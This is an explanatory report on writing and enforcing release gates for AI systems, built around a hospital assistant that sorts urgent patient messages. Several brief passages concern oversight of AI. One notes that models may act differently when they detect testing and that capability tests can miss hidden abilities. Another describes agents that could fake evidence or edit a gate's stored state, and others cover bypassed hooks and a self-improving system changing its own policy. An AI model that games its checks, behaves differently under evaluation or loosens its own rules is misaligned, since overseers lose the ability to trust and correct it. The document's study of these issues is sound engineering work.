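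Sequential tests let people look at the results at any time without raising the error rate. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that a hospital's assistant misses 1% or more of urgent messages. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, for every urgent message the assistant catches, and by 0.1 for every one it misses. If the true miss rate is 1% or higher, the stake does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

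The hospital can therefore pass the version as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes 332 messages without a miss or 587 with one. Tests of fixed size would need only 299 or 473, but this test lets the hospital check the results every day and continue after a miss without breaking the rule. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests are sometimes conclusive after only 20 cases, but no test can show a miss rate below 1% with so few.

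Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a different stopping rule, *optstop*, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs with little change in the scores. By default it is more cautious when a system succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success can reveal a dangerous ability. The hospital is instead concerned about rare failures. For an assistant that catches 99.5% of urgent messages, the extra caution would apply only if the hospital recorded each miss as a "success".

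Retries can also happen within a single test, because a language model may give different answers to the same message. Suppose the assistant labels a message about chest pain correctly 90% of the time. If engineers run the case up to three times and accept any correct answer, it passes 99.9% of the time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead requires all of three to five runs to succeed, a measure called pass^k. With three runs, the assistant would pass this case 73% of the time. Accepting any success makes more sense when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that explains how to make a weapon in one of five attempts has that ability.

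### AGO's statistical gate

A hospital that already uses an assistant also needs to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. Comparing the two can take more evidence than setting an upper bound on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

AGO, the Italian consulting firm's gate, often has to compare versions with between a few dozen and a few hundred test cases. Besides the rules for missing and failed checks, it has a statistical gate that estimates how likely the new version is to be worse. Zeloni and colleagues describe the following steps:

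1. Sort the test cases into groups, such as general questions and critical ones.
2. For each group and version, calculate a range of plausible pass rates. AGO starts by treating all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results. If a version passes 28 of 30 cases, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(29, 3), with a mean of 91% and a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%.
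3. Draw many random pass rates from these distributions and combine the groups, weighted by their share of the test or of real use.
4. Count how often the new version comes out worse than the old one by more than a margin δ, which is 3 percentage points by default.

The result is the regression risk:

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

ρ is the probability that the new version's pass rate, p_B, is more than three percentage points below the old version's, p_A. By default, AGO blocks the new version if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it to a person if ρ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and otherwise promotes it. It can therefore promote a version with a 49% chance of being more than three percentage points worse.

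Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions whose pass rate was five percentage points lower in every group. They compared AGO with a naive gate that promotes a version if its measured pass rate is no more than three percentage points below the old version's. With a stricter cut-off of 0.4 for human review, AGO promoted between 22.2% and 35.1% of the worse versions, depending on the number of test cases, while the naive gate promoted between 29.3% and 41.8%.

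Many regressions still pass the stricter AGO gate. With 200 test cases, it promoted 222 of 1,000 worse versions, sent 416 to a person and blocked 362. With 20 cases, it promoted 330. It also held or blocked 24% to 49% of versions that were no different from the old one.

With the default cut-off of 0.5, AGO promoted between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse versions, no better than the naive gate. The regression risk is below 0.5 roughly when the best estimate of the new version's loss is less than three percentage points, which is nearly the naive gate's rule. AGO calculates the uncertainty, but at this cut-off the uncertainty hardly affects which versions are promoted.

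The small tests are part of the problem. With 200 cases per version, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 3.6 percentage points, and a five-point loss exceeds the margin by only two points. The rule also matters. The hospital's first criterion blocks a version until there is strong evidence that it is safe, whereas AGO promotes a version unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. A gate that promoted only when ρ was below 0.05 would stop far more regressions, but it would also send many more good versions to a person.

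The two versions usually answer the same questions, but AGO's comparison doesn't take this into account. REUSE uses only the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the new version wins 15 of these and loses five, an equally good version would do at least this well about 2% of the time, however many questions both got right. Zeloni and colleagues plan to add a paired comparison to AGO.

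### When a language model grades the answers

The statistics so far assume that someone knows which answers are correct. AGO relies on a language model for some of these judgments, for instance whether an answer is supported by the documents it used. Zeloni and colleagues tested two such graders on the same 1,200 answers from a public benchmark, 100 from each of 12 datasets. They measured each grader's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen supported answer above a randomly chosen unsupported one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

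The cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.603, and GPT-4o scored 0.783. The cheaper model's output didn't reveal its lower score, because its grades were always in the right format and came with plausible explanations. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on another dataset. Newer models may do better, but a team can't know this for its own documents without checking. The reference labels also came from language models, which the benchmark's creators had calibrated against human judgements. For release decisions, AGO requires at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently.

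Errors in grading are especially serious when the threshold is strict. Suppose the hospital asks a language model whether each urgent message got the right label, and the model recognizes 95% of right labels and 95% of wrong ones. An assistant that misses nothing would then appear to miss 5%, and one that misses 1% would appear to miss 5.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that corrects for this:

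θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers that the grader accepts, q₁ is the share of correct answers it recognizes, q₀ is the share of wrong answers it recognizes, and θ is the corrected share of right answers. For the second assistant, p is 0.941 and the formula correctly gives 0.99. But if the hospital puts q₁ at 96% when it is really 95%, the estimated miss rate rises from 1% to 2.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise found that corrected estimates can become unstable when there are few labelled cases, and that checks on a poor grader can reveal the problem but not fully solve it. The hospital should have nurses decide which messages are urgent for the criterion on urgent messages.

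### What more test cases cannot fix

A confidence bound applies only to the kind of messages in the test. Suppose the assistant misses 0.1% of urgent messages in English and 5% in other languages, and a third of urgent messages are in other languages, so its overall miss rate is about 1.7%. If the tests contain only English messages, the assistant passes the 300-message test 74% of the time and the 1,941-message test almost always, so the larger test makes the hospital more confident in a wrong conclusion.

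Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. By one measure of wording, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other, but only 0.057 to the real questions. A clean result on these benchmarks therefore gives little assurance about ordinary users. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks badly, since the real questions came from ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues' audits look for groups of cases in which a system does badly, but a clean audit shows that no such group exists only if the auditor's method would have found one.

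Test cases can also be less independent than they look. If the hospital writes 30 situations and words each one ten ways, an assistant that fails one version of a message will probably fail others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per situation and r is the correlation between their results. With ten cases per situation and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 messages provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. If the assistant misses none, the upper bound is then about 1.9% instead of 1%, although this is only an approximation.

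Such results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response, but testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the rate users would experience.

A criterion also loses value once developers train or adjust a system to meet it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends turning every failure in real use into a permanent test case, and never dropping a failing case to get a build to pass. This helps keep the same mistake from recurring. But once engineers have fixed the assistant's response to the message about the heavy arm, that response gives little evidence of how the assistant will handle new messages. The hospital needs one set of test cases from known failures, which every version must pass,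 and a separate set that the supplier has never seen, which the hospital uses to estimate the miss rate.

Even an unseen test stops being useful when nearly every version gets a perfect score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, known as saturation. Every build of the marketing assistant scored 100% for keeping context, so this criterion could not distinguish between them. Harder questions can make scores differ again, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

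A threshold also needs evidence that the test measures the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the tasks are only weakly linked to the quality they are meant to measure. The hospital might count a message as urgent if a nurse labelled it urgent at the time. If tired nurses overlooked some heart attacks, an assistant that copied their mistakes would get full marks. Checking what later happened to the patients would give better labels.

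Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence that this changes their behaviour and some that it has little effect, but Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

When a frontier developer tests a model against a capability threshold in its policy, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities. Better prompts, extra training or more computing time can reveal abilities that a simple test misses. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, for certain tasks, such differences in method mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would. It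 acknowledges that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which they have done enough.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends treating the results as lower bounds on what a model can do, and leaving a safety margin. The hospital can put an upper bound on the rate of missed messages because it can sample the messages its patients send, but nobody can randomly sample all the methods someone might use to get a dangerous answer from a model.

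Testers can at least find out how good their methods are by first trying them, as Kaur suggests, on a model known to have the ability. If a method detects the ability in 90% of capable models and gives a false alarm for 10% of incapable ones, a negative result lowers the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of nine. If the false alarm rate is 85%, the odds fall by only a third. Kaur found that developers often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful ability.

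## Writing release criteria that software can check and enforce

To have software apply its four criteria, the hospital must write them as policy as code, meaning rules in a form that a program can evaluate and enforce. Each rule names a field in the test record, an operator such as "less than", a value, the evidence that must supply the field, and the outcome if the rule fails. The hospital's policy file needs five rules, because the third criterion covers two separate facts:

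| Field | Operator | Value | Required evidence | If the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `urgent_miss_upper_bound` | < | 1% | Signed test report | Block |
| `correct_share` | ≥ | 90% | Signed test report | Block |
| `tested_version` | = | the version up for release | Signed test report | Hold |
| `days_since_test` | ≤ | 30 | Signed test report | Hold |
| `rollback_result` | = | "succeeded" | Signed rollback record | Block |

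The file must also specify how the results combine. If any rule blocks, the gate blocks. Otherwise, if any rule holds or any field is missing, the gate holds. It passes the version only when all five rules have returned a result and are met. *Set Up Inline Deployment Gates*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, documents a commercial format of this kind. Each rule in that format has a type, a name and a set of options, and the gate passes only if every rule passes.

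Suppose the gate checks a version on 13 April. The assistant missed 8 of 1,941 urgent messages, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at about 0.74%. It sorted 93% of all messages correctly, the version matches, and the return to the previous version succeeded. But the gate holds the version because the test finished on 3 March, 41 days earlier. A block would be wrong because nothing in the record counts against the assistant. Patients may write about different things in April than they did in the flu season, and a new test will show whether the assistant still sorts their messages accurately.

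Writing the rule as code also forces the hospital to choose the date from which it counts the 30 days. Two people reading the criterion on paper could assume different dates without noticing. If the hospital counts from the end of the test, this record is 11 days too old. If it counts from when patients sent the messages, no test of this size could pass, because the hospital needs seven weeks to collect them.

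The gate should also determine whatever it can itself. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of how to verify that AI agents have finished their work, advises "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". The supplier's report should therefore give the 8 misses and the 1,941 messages, and the gate should calculate the upper bound. A supplier that submitted its own bound might use the textbook formula, which gives too low a figure.

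### From a test result to a release

The policy file is one link in a chain of five steps:

1. A test program runs the assistant on the test messages and writes down the results.
2. A signing system turns the results into an attestation, a signed record of what was tested, on which version, and with what result.
3. The gate checks the attestation's signature, version and age.
4. A policy engine compares the values with the rules and returns a decision.
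5. The deployment system carries out the decision. It either starts the new version or leaves the old one running.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the middle of this chain in detail. They work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs, and they want a signed record of what AI coding agents did. They use a general attestation format that suits test results equally well. Each attestation identifies the version it covers by a digest, a short string calculated from a file's contents. The digest changes whenever the contents do, so nobody can present last month's attestation as evidence about today's version.

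Before comparing any scores, Kainan and Hershman's gate checks that the signature comes from an authorized signer and that the statement is of the expected type. It compares the digest with the version it obtained independently and recalculates the digest of every log that the attestation cites. If evidence is missing or any of these checks fails, the gate blocks deployment. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report on them in operation.

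The digest is a weak point for the hospital if the assistant calls a language model on the supplier's servers, because the hospital can calculate a digest for its own instructions and settings but not for the model. JFrog's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, but both are optional because this information isn't always known. The hospital would have to rely on the supplier's contractual promise that a version name always refers to the same model.

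A valid signature shows that the authorized signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. As Kainan and Hershman point out, it doesn't show that the claims are true or that the record is complete. A supplier could get its best result properly signed and leave out its failed attempts, so the supplier must not control the signing system.

*IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI agents, moved in stages towards criteria that software can check and enforce. At first, the agent marked each criterion as met, and the gate checked only the marks. In later versions, the gate blocked progress until the required document existed. For tests, it relied on a separate process that monitored the test runs and wrote the result to a field that none of the agent's tools could change. Even so, an agent with access to the files could write an empty document or edit the gate's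 stored state directly. The separate process also led to four projects being wrongly blocked after all their tests had passed, because it could not read the output.

Once the evidence has passed these checks, the policy engine can decide. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, write its task as

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π the set of policies, d the decision, and Γ the obligations that come with it, such as notifying someone or getting a person's approval. A request specifies who wants to do what, to which resource, and in what context. In the example, the release pipeline submits a request to deploy a version of the assistant, with the test record as context. The engine returns "hold" and two obligations, to ask the supplier for a new test and to log the decision.

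UPA is a company's proposal for controlling what AI agents do at work, but a release gate also needs obligations. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a case sent to a person can stay suspended indefinitely unless it has a named owner and a way to resume. If nobody is told about the hold on 13 April, it has the same effect as a block.

The engine only returns a decision, so the first four steps are advisory if the deployment system will start any version it is given.

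### Where enforcement fails

Jeon's sensor software passed builds because some of its checks had returned nothing. Ordinary settings on widely used platforms can have the same effect. On GitHub, where developers store code and run release pipelines, a skipped job reports its status as "Success". According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job does not stop developers from merging a change into the main version, even if the job is a required check.

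GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a job counts as successful if a condition in the pipeline skips it, but if a filter skips the whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge. If an engineer saves time by adding a job condition that runs the urgent-message test only when the model file has changed, a version with the same model but completely rewritten instructions would skip the test and pass.

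CircleCI, which runs such pipelines for other companies, had planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successes. It decided instead not to report them at all, so that required checks have to run, according to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*.

A missing program can also disable a gate. Jarmak set up a hook, a small program that runs automatically before an action, to stop an AI agent from changing code until there was a reproducible failure to fix. The hook stopped enforcing this rule on a machine that lacked a program the hook needed. In another of Jarmak's systems, missing components let scripts bypass a queue where they should have waited for a person's approval. These examples come from one engineer, so they can't show how common such failures are.

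Some gates have a trial mode that lets everything through. When Datadog's `dry_run` setting is on, the gate always returns "pass" to the pipeline and shows the real result only on a web page. Datadog recommends this for the first week or two, so that a team can see what the gate would have blocked before it affects anyone. If the team forgets to turn the setting off, the gate will keep returning "pass". Teams can also turn the setting on for individual rules, so an active gate can contain rules that it doesn't enforce.

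A team also has to decide whether an unavailable gate should let the release through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Datadog's sample script tries up to three times to start an evaluation on the company's service. If all three attempts end in server errors, the script reports success so that an outage at Datadog doesn't stop its customers' releases.

The script as printed also has a fault: after trying to start an evaluation, it checks only whether it has used all three attempts. If the first two fail and the third starts an evaluation, the script reports success without waiting for the result. When it does wait, it fails closed, reporting a failure if no result arrives within three hours. A team that copied the script would have a gate that fails open in some circumstances and closed in others, probably without having chosen either.

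Google's Binary Authorization checks container images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run) before a cluster of servers starts them. If the check is unavailable or times out and the image runs anyway, known as failing open, the log records the result as unknown, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. For clusters on customers' own premises, a setting determines whether images may run when the cluster cannot reach Google Cloud. The log has separate messages for blocked deployments, emergency bypasses, fail-open cases and trial-mode passes, so an auditor can count the releases that ran unchecked.

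Failing open is sometimes reasonable. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts gates on the individual actions of AI agents and lets an action go ahead if the gate crashes, because a faulty gate would otherwise wrongly block actions. An agent takes many actions, and most of them are harmless. The hospital's release gate should still fail closed, because the hospital releases new versions only occasionally, and nurses can keep using the old version for another day if the gate breaks. Returning to the previous version must not depend on the gate, though, because a broken gate could then keep a harmful version in use.

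These faults are not visible while the gate is passing good versions. Jarmak recommends removing the gate's dependencies one at a time in an isolated environment and checking that a rejected release cannot go ahead by any route. The hospital could also test the gate with a record showing a 3% miss rate, a record with the wrong signature and an empty record.

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, makes software tests a permanent part of the release gate. The software checks each safety rule on a simplified model of the system, and must also reject models that Soni deliberately broke. In one of these broken models, an action could bypass the central control, and the checker found the shortest way to do so, which took four steps.

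Engineers shouldn't be the only people who devise faults to test their own gate. *Bounded Loops* found that gate authors document where their gate is too permissive but overlook where it is too strict. It also counted 14 cases in which work that had lost its content passed because the gate checked only its structure. A test report with all the right headings and no results would pass such a gate.

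### What "no override" means in software

The hospital can announce that nobody may release a version the gate has blocked, but its software settings determine whether anyone can. GitHub (2023) introduced a "break glass" bypass that lets administrators force a waiting deployment past all the protection rules. The bypass is on by default, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, but a team can turn it off for each environment, such as the one that receives patients' messages. An administrator who uses the bypass selects the environment and writes a comment, according to GitHub's *Review deployments*. GitHub can also require a reviewer's approval and prevent the person who started a deployment from approving it.

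Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that users of its container system can run an image that the policy forbids just by adding a label to the deployment request. The log records every use of the label, even if the image would have passed anyway, and can trigger an alert. An older form of the label still works, so a hospital that wanted to reject any request containing the label would have to check for both forms. On Cloud Run, another Google Cloud service, users bypass the policy with a button and are asked for a justification.

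On GitHub, people with a certain role can bypass the gate, and the team can remove that ability. In Google's container system, anyone who can write the deployment request can include a bypass in it unless another control stops them. Google logs the bypass automatically, so nobody has to remember to report it, while GitHub provides a comment field for the reason. A comment or log entry alone does not ensure that anyone finishes the missing test. Jarmak proposes that the record of a bypass include the person responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the required follow-up.

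Forbidding such bypasses altogether, as some people would, still leaves other ways around the gate. GitHub lets anyone with write permission to a repository set the state of any status check, so an engineer could mark the urgent-message test as passed by hand. Someone with server access could install the version directly, and the administrator who disabled the bypass could restore it.

Software therefore can't make an override impossible for everyone who controls it. But the hospital can ensure that no single person can release a blocked version and that any attempt leaves a record. That record also needs protection from deletion, because a signature only reveals changes to it.

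### Who controls the rules

Even with the bypass turned off, an engineer on the project who can edit the policy file can get past a block by raising the limit on missed urgent messages and running the gate again. The gate's log will then show an ordinary pass.

Datadog's inline gates make release rules easy to change, since the rules are in the evaluation request or in a file that developers can keep in the same repository as the program. Developers like being able to adapt the rules to each release, but one change can then contain both a new version and a looser rule for it. On Google Cloud, one command replaces the whole policy. Google's example imports a policy that rejects every image, but somebody with the same permission could import one that accepts every image.

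If overrides are forbidden, someone outside the project must therefore control changes to the rules. Kainan and Hershman count the policy engine and its rules among the parts a team must trust before it can trust the gate. The hospital should keep the policy file where neither the supplier nor the project team can edit it, and log a digest of the file with each decision. A reviewer could then see that the block and the later pass came from different rules.

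The test messages, their labels, the list of authorized signers and the trial-mode setting need the same protection as the threshold. Otherwise, someone could get a failing model through the gate by, for example, removing the 50 hardest messages from the test instead of changing the threshold.

Soni describes Antahkarana, a system that runs AI agents and can propose changes to its own policy. The system may apply a stricter rule by itself, but a person must always approve a looser one. Under the same approach, the hospital's project team could lower the limit on missed urgent messages from 1% to 0.5% without outside approval, but raising it to 5% would require approval from a committee of clinicians outside the project.

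This is a good default for the limit itself, but other changes are harder to classify. If the team replaces old test messages with new ones, the test may become easier or harder, and the team can't tell which until it has run the test on several versions. The committee should approve these changes too.

Soni also requires developers to write the acceptance test for a new capability before building it, so that they cannot adjust the target to fit their results. The test must be a claim that a measurement could disprove and that software can check. Every change must also pass all earlier tests.

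Soni reports that the suite grew from 122 tests to 563 over six further releases, while the original action-safety rules never changed. In one experiment, the gates let a small model improve from 20% to 70% accuracy on questions it had not trained on, and rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. Because Soni wrote the system and its tests and reported the results, the study shows that one developer could keep to this method but can't show that the tests covered the right dangers.

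If the hospital wants the assistant to sort messages in Spanish, the committee would set a limit on missed urgent Spanish messages before the supplier starts work, so that nobody could set the limit to match the supplier's results. An early limit doesn't help with problems that nobody has thought of, so the committee must still be able to change the rules. It can avoid the engineer's trick by applying a looser limit only to versions that nobody has tested yet.

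### Criteria that resist encoding

Suppose the committee adds another criterion, "the remaining risk to patients is acceptable". No field in the test record shows whether this is true. A policy engine can compare two fields, but Kainan and Hershman note that it can't even determine whether a code change meets a requirement written in ordinary prose. The hospital would have to use a proxy that software can check.

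A hospital might set a numerical release criterion for software that flags urgent patient messages, such as a 1% limit on missed urgent messages. This limit treats a missed heart attack and a missed infected cut as equally bad. It also ignores whether the misses fall mainly on one group of patients and whether a nurse would notice them in time. The hospital could weight each miss by its severity, but then someone has to choose the weights, and the resulting score doesn't show the judgement they made about acceptable risk.

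Jarmak points out that a numerical gate can also stop releases reliably even if its score has little to do with the failures people care about. One of Jarmak's gates required a quality score of 850 out of 1,000, and a change scored 950 on its sixth review. Jarmak did not measure how many defects got past this gate, so it is unclear how well the 950 reflected the change's quality.

Alternatively, the hospital could require a signature with the rule `risk_accepted_by = medical_director`. Software can check this easily, but the check confirms only that the director signed. Jarmak suggests replacing questions like "Have you reviewed this?" with ones that need specific evidence. On the form, the hospital could ask her which patients would suffer most from a missed message and which test result covers them. She could still answer badly, but other people could check her answer.

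Some evidence suggests that such questions help. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which steps that made people think for themselves reduced overreliance on AI advice, while explanations of the advice did not. The most effective steps were the least popular, so a hospital that judged its form by how much staff liked it might remove the most useful questions.

The hospital could also ask a language model to judge, as Kainan and Hershman propose for rules written in ordinary language, such as a rule that an agent must keep to its task. The verdict goes into a separate signed record that names the model and its version, so people can trace it. The verdict may still be wrong, and a model that grades answers imperfectly is unlikely to judge acceptable risk any better. Kainan and Hershman use such verdicts to pick out cases that need human attention. For a criterion such as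 acceptable risk, the gate can check that the evidence is complete, recent and about the right version, then hold the release until a named person has decided.

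## Should overrides be forbidden?

When the gate holds a release for a named person, that person can approve or refuse it. When the gate blocks a release, the hospital must either let someone override the block, as the medical director did during the flu outbreak, or forbid overrides in all circumstances.

### The case for a ban

The person who decides whether to override a gate often gains from the release. A project manager gets to launch on time, and a director can tell the board that waiting times have fallen. If the AI assistant then misses a heart attack, the harm falls on a patient who had no say in the decision.

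The hospital could instead give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the release, such as a clinician from another department. But she would probably refuse too often. She would face an inquiry if she approved a bad release, whereas nobody would trace a death to a release she refused.

Override requests also come when the pressure to release is greatest, after a version has failed a test and when the hospital may already have announced the launch and trained its staff. The hospital chose the 1% limit months earlier, with no particular version in mind, and was probably in a better position to judge then. But urgency can be a good reason to act. If messages are waiting two days for a nurse, patients may be coming to harm, and a ban on overrides would apply even in a real emergency.

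A rule also loses its power to deter if people expect someone to waive it, even someone impartial and well informed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) made this argument about economic policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The background paper to their Nobel Prize (2004) describes it as a problem of time consistency, in which the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if there were houses, it would protect them with expensive dams. If people were sure the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will, so they build the houses, and then the government builds the dams. Every decision is sensible at the time, but the result is the one the government wanted to avoid. Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers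 don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen.

A supplier can put the hospital in the same position. Suppose the supplier delivers the assistant late and poorly tested. By the time the gate blocks the assistant, the hospital has trained its nurses to use it and let its temporary staff go. Releasing it may then be the best option left. A supplier that foresees this has little reason to do the testing.

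Kydland and Prescott show the problem with two periods. Let S measure how well things turn out for society, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the policy in the second period. A policymaker who simply does what is best in the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best policy to commit to in advance has an extra term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

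The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand, multiplied by the value of what they do. In the hospital example, x₁ is the supplier's testing and π₂ is the director's decision. By the time she decides, the supplier has either done its testing or not, so she ignores this term, as an independent reviewer would.

This also means early overrides can look better than they are. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit to suit how firms were currently investing. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated, and ended up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. The director's first override may likewise turn out well because the supplier expected the rule to hold and tested the assistant thoroughly. A director who understands this may want the hospital to remove her power to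 override.

The best reply is that a gate can still deter suppliers from skipping tests as long as overrides are unlikely. Suppose proper testing costs the supplier €50,000, a block costs it €200,000, and the gate always blocks an assistant that hasn't been properly tested. If the supplier expects an override with probability p, skipping the tests costs it (1 − p) × €200,000 on average, so testing is cheaper as long as p is below 75%. If testing cost €150,000, p would have to be below 25%.

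The reason for the override matters too. The extra term is zero if the expected policy doesn't affect what the supplier does. For example, if the director may override the gate only when the hospital's own test system has broken down, the supplier gains nothing by testing less. Kydland and Prescott also allow exceptions, suggesting that rules be made slow to change "in all but emergency situations". In *Optimal Discretion*, Lengwiler and Orphanides (1999) studied a model with the same time-consistency problem and found that if discretion makes policy more flexible, a rule is best only under certain circumstances.

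### The case against a ban

No set of criteria covers every case. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) argues that people can foresee only that something unforeseen will happen. For example, a central bank with a 2% inflation target should not keep to it through a bank run or a war.

Suppose the hospital discovers that the version it is using misses 4% of urgent messages. A replacement is ready, but the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.2%, which is over the limit, so the gate blocks it. If tired nurses miss 6% when they sort by hand, switching the assistant off would be even worse. A ban on overrides therefore keeps a dangerous version in use, because the criteria compare the replacement with a fixed limit and nobody thought to compare it with the old version.

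Supporters of a ban can reply that the hospital should add this comparison to its rules, and that an exception for unforeseen cases is hard to confine. Lohmann makes a similar point about the inflation target. If the central bank may depart from it for good reasons, those reasons may come to include helping a politician win re-election. But under a ban, the old version would keep missing patients' messages until the hospital changed its rules.

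Gates also block good versions. The test that allows no misses in 300 urgent messages blocks about a quarter of versions with a true miss rate of 0.1%. The usual remedy is more evidence. Even if overrides are banned, the hospital can test a blocked version again on fresh messages, provided that it fixed the number of attempts in advance. But the larger test of 1,941 messages takes seven weeks, and a good version stays out of use until the test is finished.

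Another objection to forbidding overrides is that someone must answer for the result. If nobody can change the gate's decision, everyone can blame the gate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) points out that a person who merely presses an approval button is not supervising. Supervisors need the authority to reject or change what an AI system recommends.

This is a good argument for letting the director refuse a release, because if she can stop any version, she is responsible for every version she lets through. It is a weaker argument for letting her release a version the gate has blocked, because the committee that chose the criteria and adopted the ban can answer for the block. The committee must then have named members who are prepared to explain to patients why a useful assistant is not available.

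Finally, people who cannot override a rule may weaken it. If the director releases a version that misses 3% of urgent messages in two clinics for thirty days, she takes a limited risk. If she instead persuades the committee to raise the limit to 5%, every later version would be allowed to miss up to 5% in every clinic. A committee that expects no exceptions may also choose a loose limit from the start.

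Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and suggest that new rules might take effect only after two years. Two years is too long for a hospital whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, but even a three-month delay would stop the committee from changing the limit to let through the version that has just failed. It would not stop a committee from setting a loose limit at the start, so someone outside the project would have to review the original limit.

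### One hundred blocked releases

Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on how often the gate is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell when it is. Suppose the gate has blocked 100 releases, of which 10 were safe and 90 unsafe. A reviewer who judges 80% of each group correctly would release 8 of the safe ones and 18 of the unsafe ones, so 18 of the 26 overrides would be mistakes.

If a bad release does five times as much harm as a wrong block, the overrides prevent 8 units of harm and cause 18 × 5 = 90. To break even, the reviewer would have to release at most a share f of the unsafe versions, where

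8 = 5 × 90 × f, so f ≈ 1.8%

If 50 of the 100 blocked releases were safe and the reviewer still released 80% of them, the limit would rise to 40 / (5 × 50) = 16%. In general, overrides pay if

f < hs / (c(1 − s))

Here s is the share of blocked releases that are safe, h is the share of these that the reviewer releases, and c is the harm from a bad release divided by the harm from a wrong block. With h at 80%, the highest acceptable values of f are:

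| Safe share of blocked releases | Equal harm | Bad release 5 times as harmful | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 34% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.8% |

With 10 safe releases and a harm ratio of five, the reviewer must be 45 times as likely to release a safe version as an unsafe one. The reviewer in the example is only four times as likely. Real reviewers' ratios would have to be measured, but 45 is a demanding standard for someone reading the same test report that the gate has already processed. To reach it, the reviewer would normally need information that the gate doesn't use.

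A better gate has a smaller share of mistaken blocks, which strengthens the case for a ban. But this share also depends on how many of the versions that suppliers submit are unsafe. Suppose a gate blocks 95% of unsafe versions and 5% of safe ones. If half of 1,000 versions are unsafe, it blocks 475 unsafe versions and 25 safe ones, so 5% of its blocks are mistaken. If only 100 are unsafe, it blocks 95 unsafe versions and 45 safe ones, so 32% are mistaken, and the limit on f rises from 0.8% to 7.6%. The case for allowing overrides therefore gets stronger if suppliers submit fewer unsafe versions and the gate stays the same.

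An average can also hide differences between criteria. Suppose the gate stopped 80 of the 100 releases for missing too many urgent messages, and only two of those releases were safe. It stopped the other 20 because their test results were too old, and eight of those were safe. The limit on f is 0.4% for the first group and about 11% for the second. The hospital might therefore forbid overrides for missed urgent messages but allow them for old test results.

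The hospital doesn't know how many of the blocked versions were safe, because it never used them. It could find out by having some of them label real messages, hiding the labels from the nurses, and later comparing the labels with what happened to the patients.

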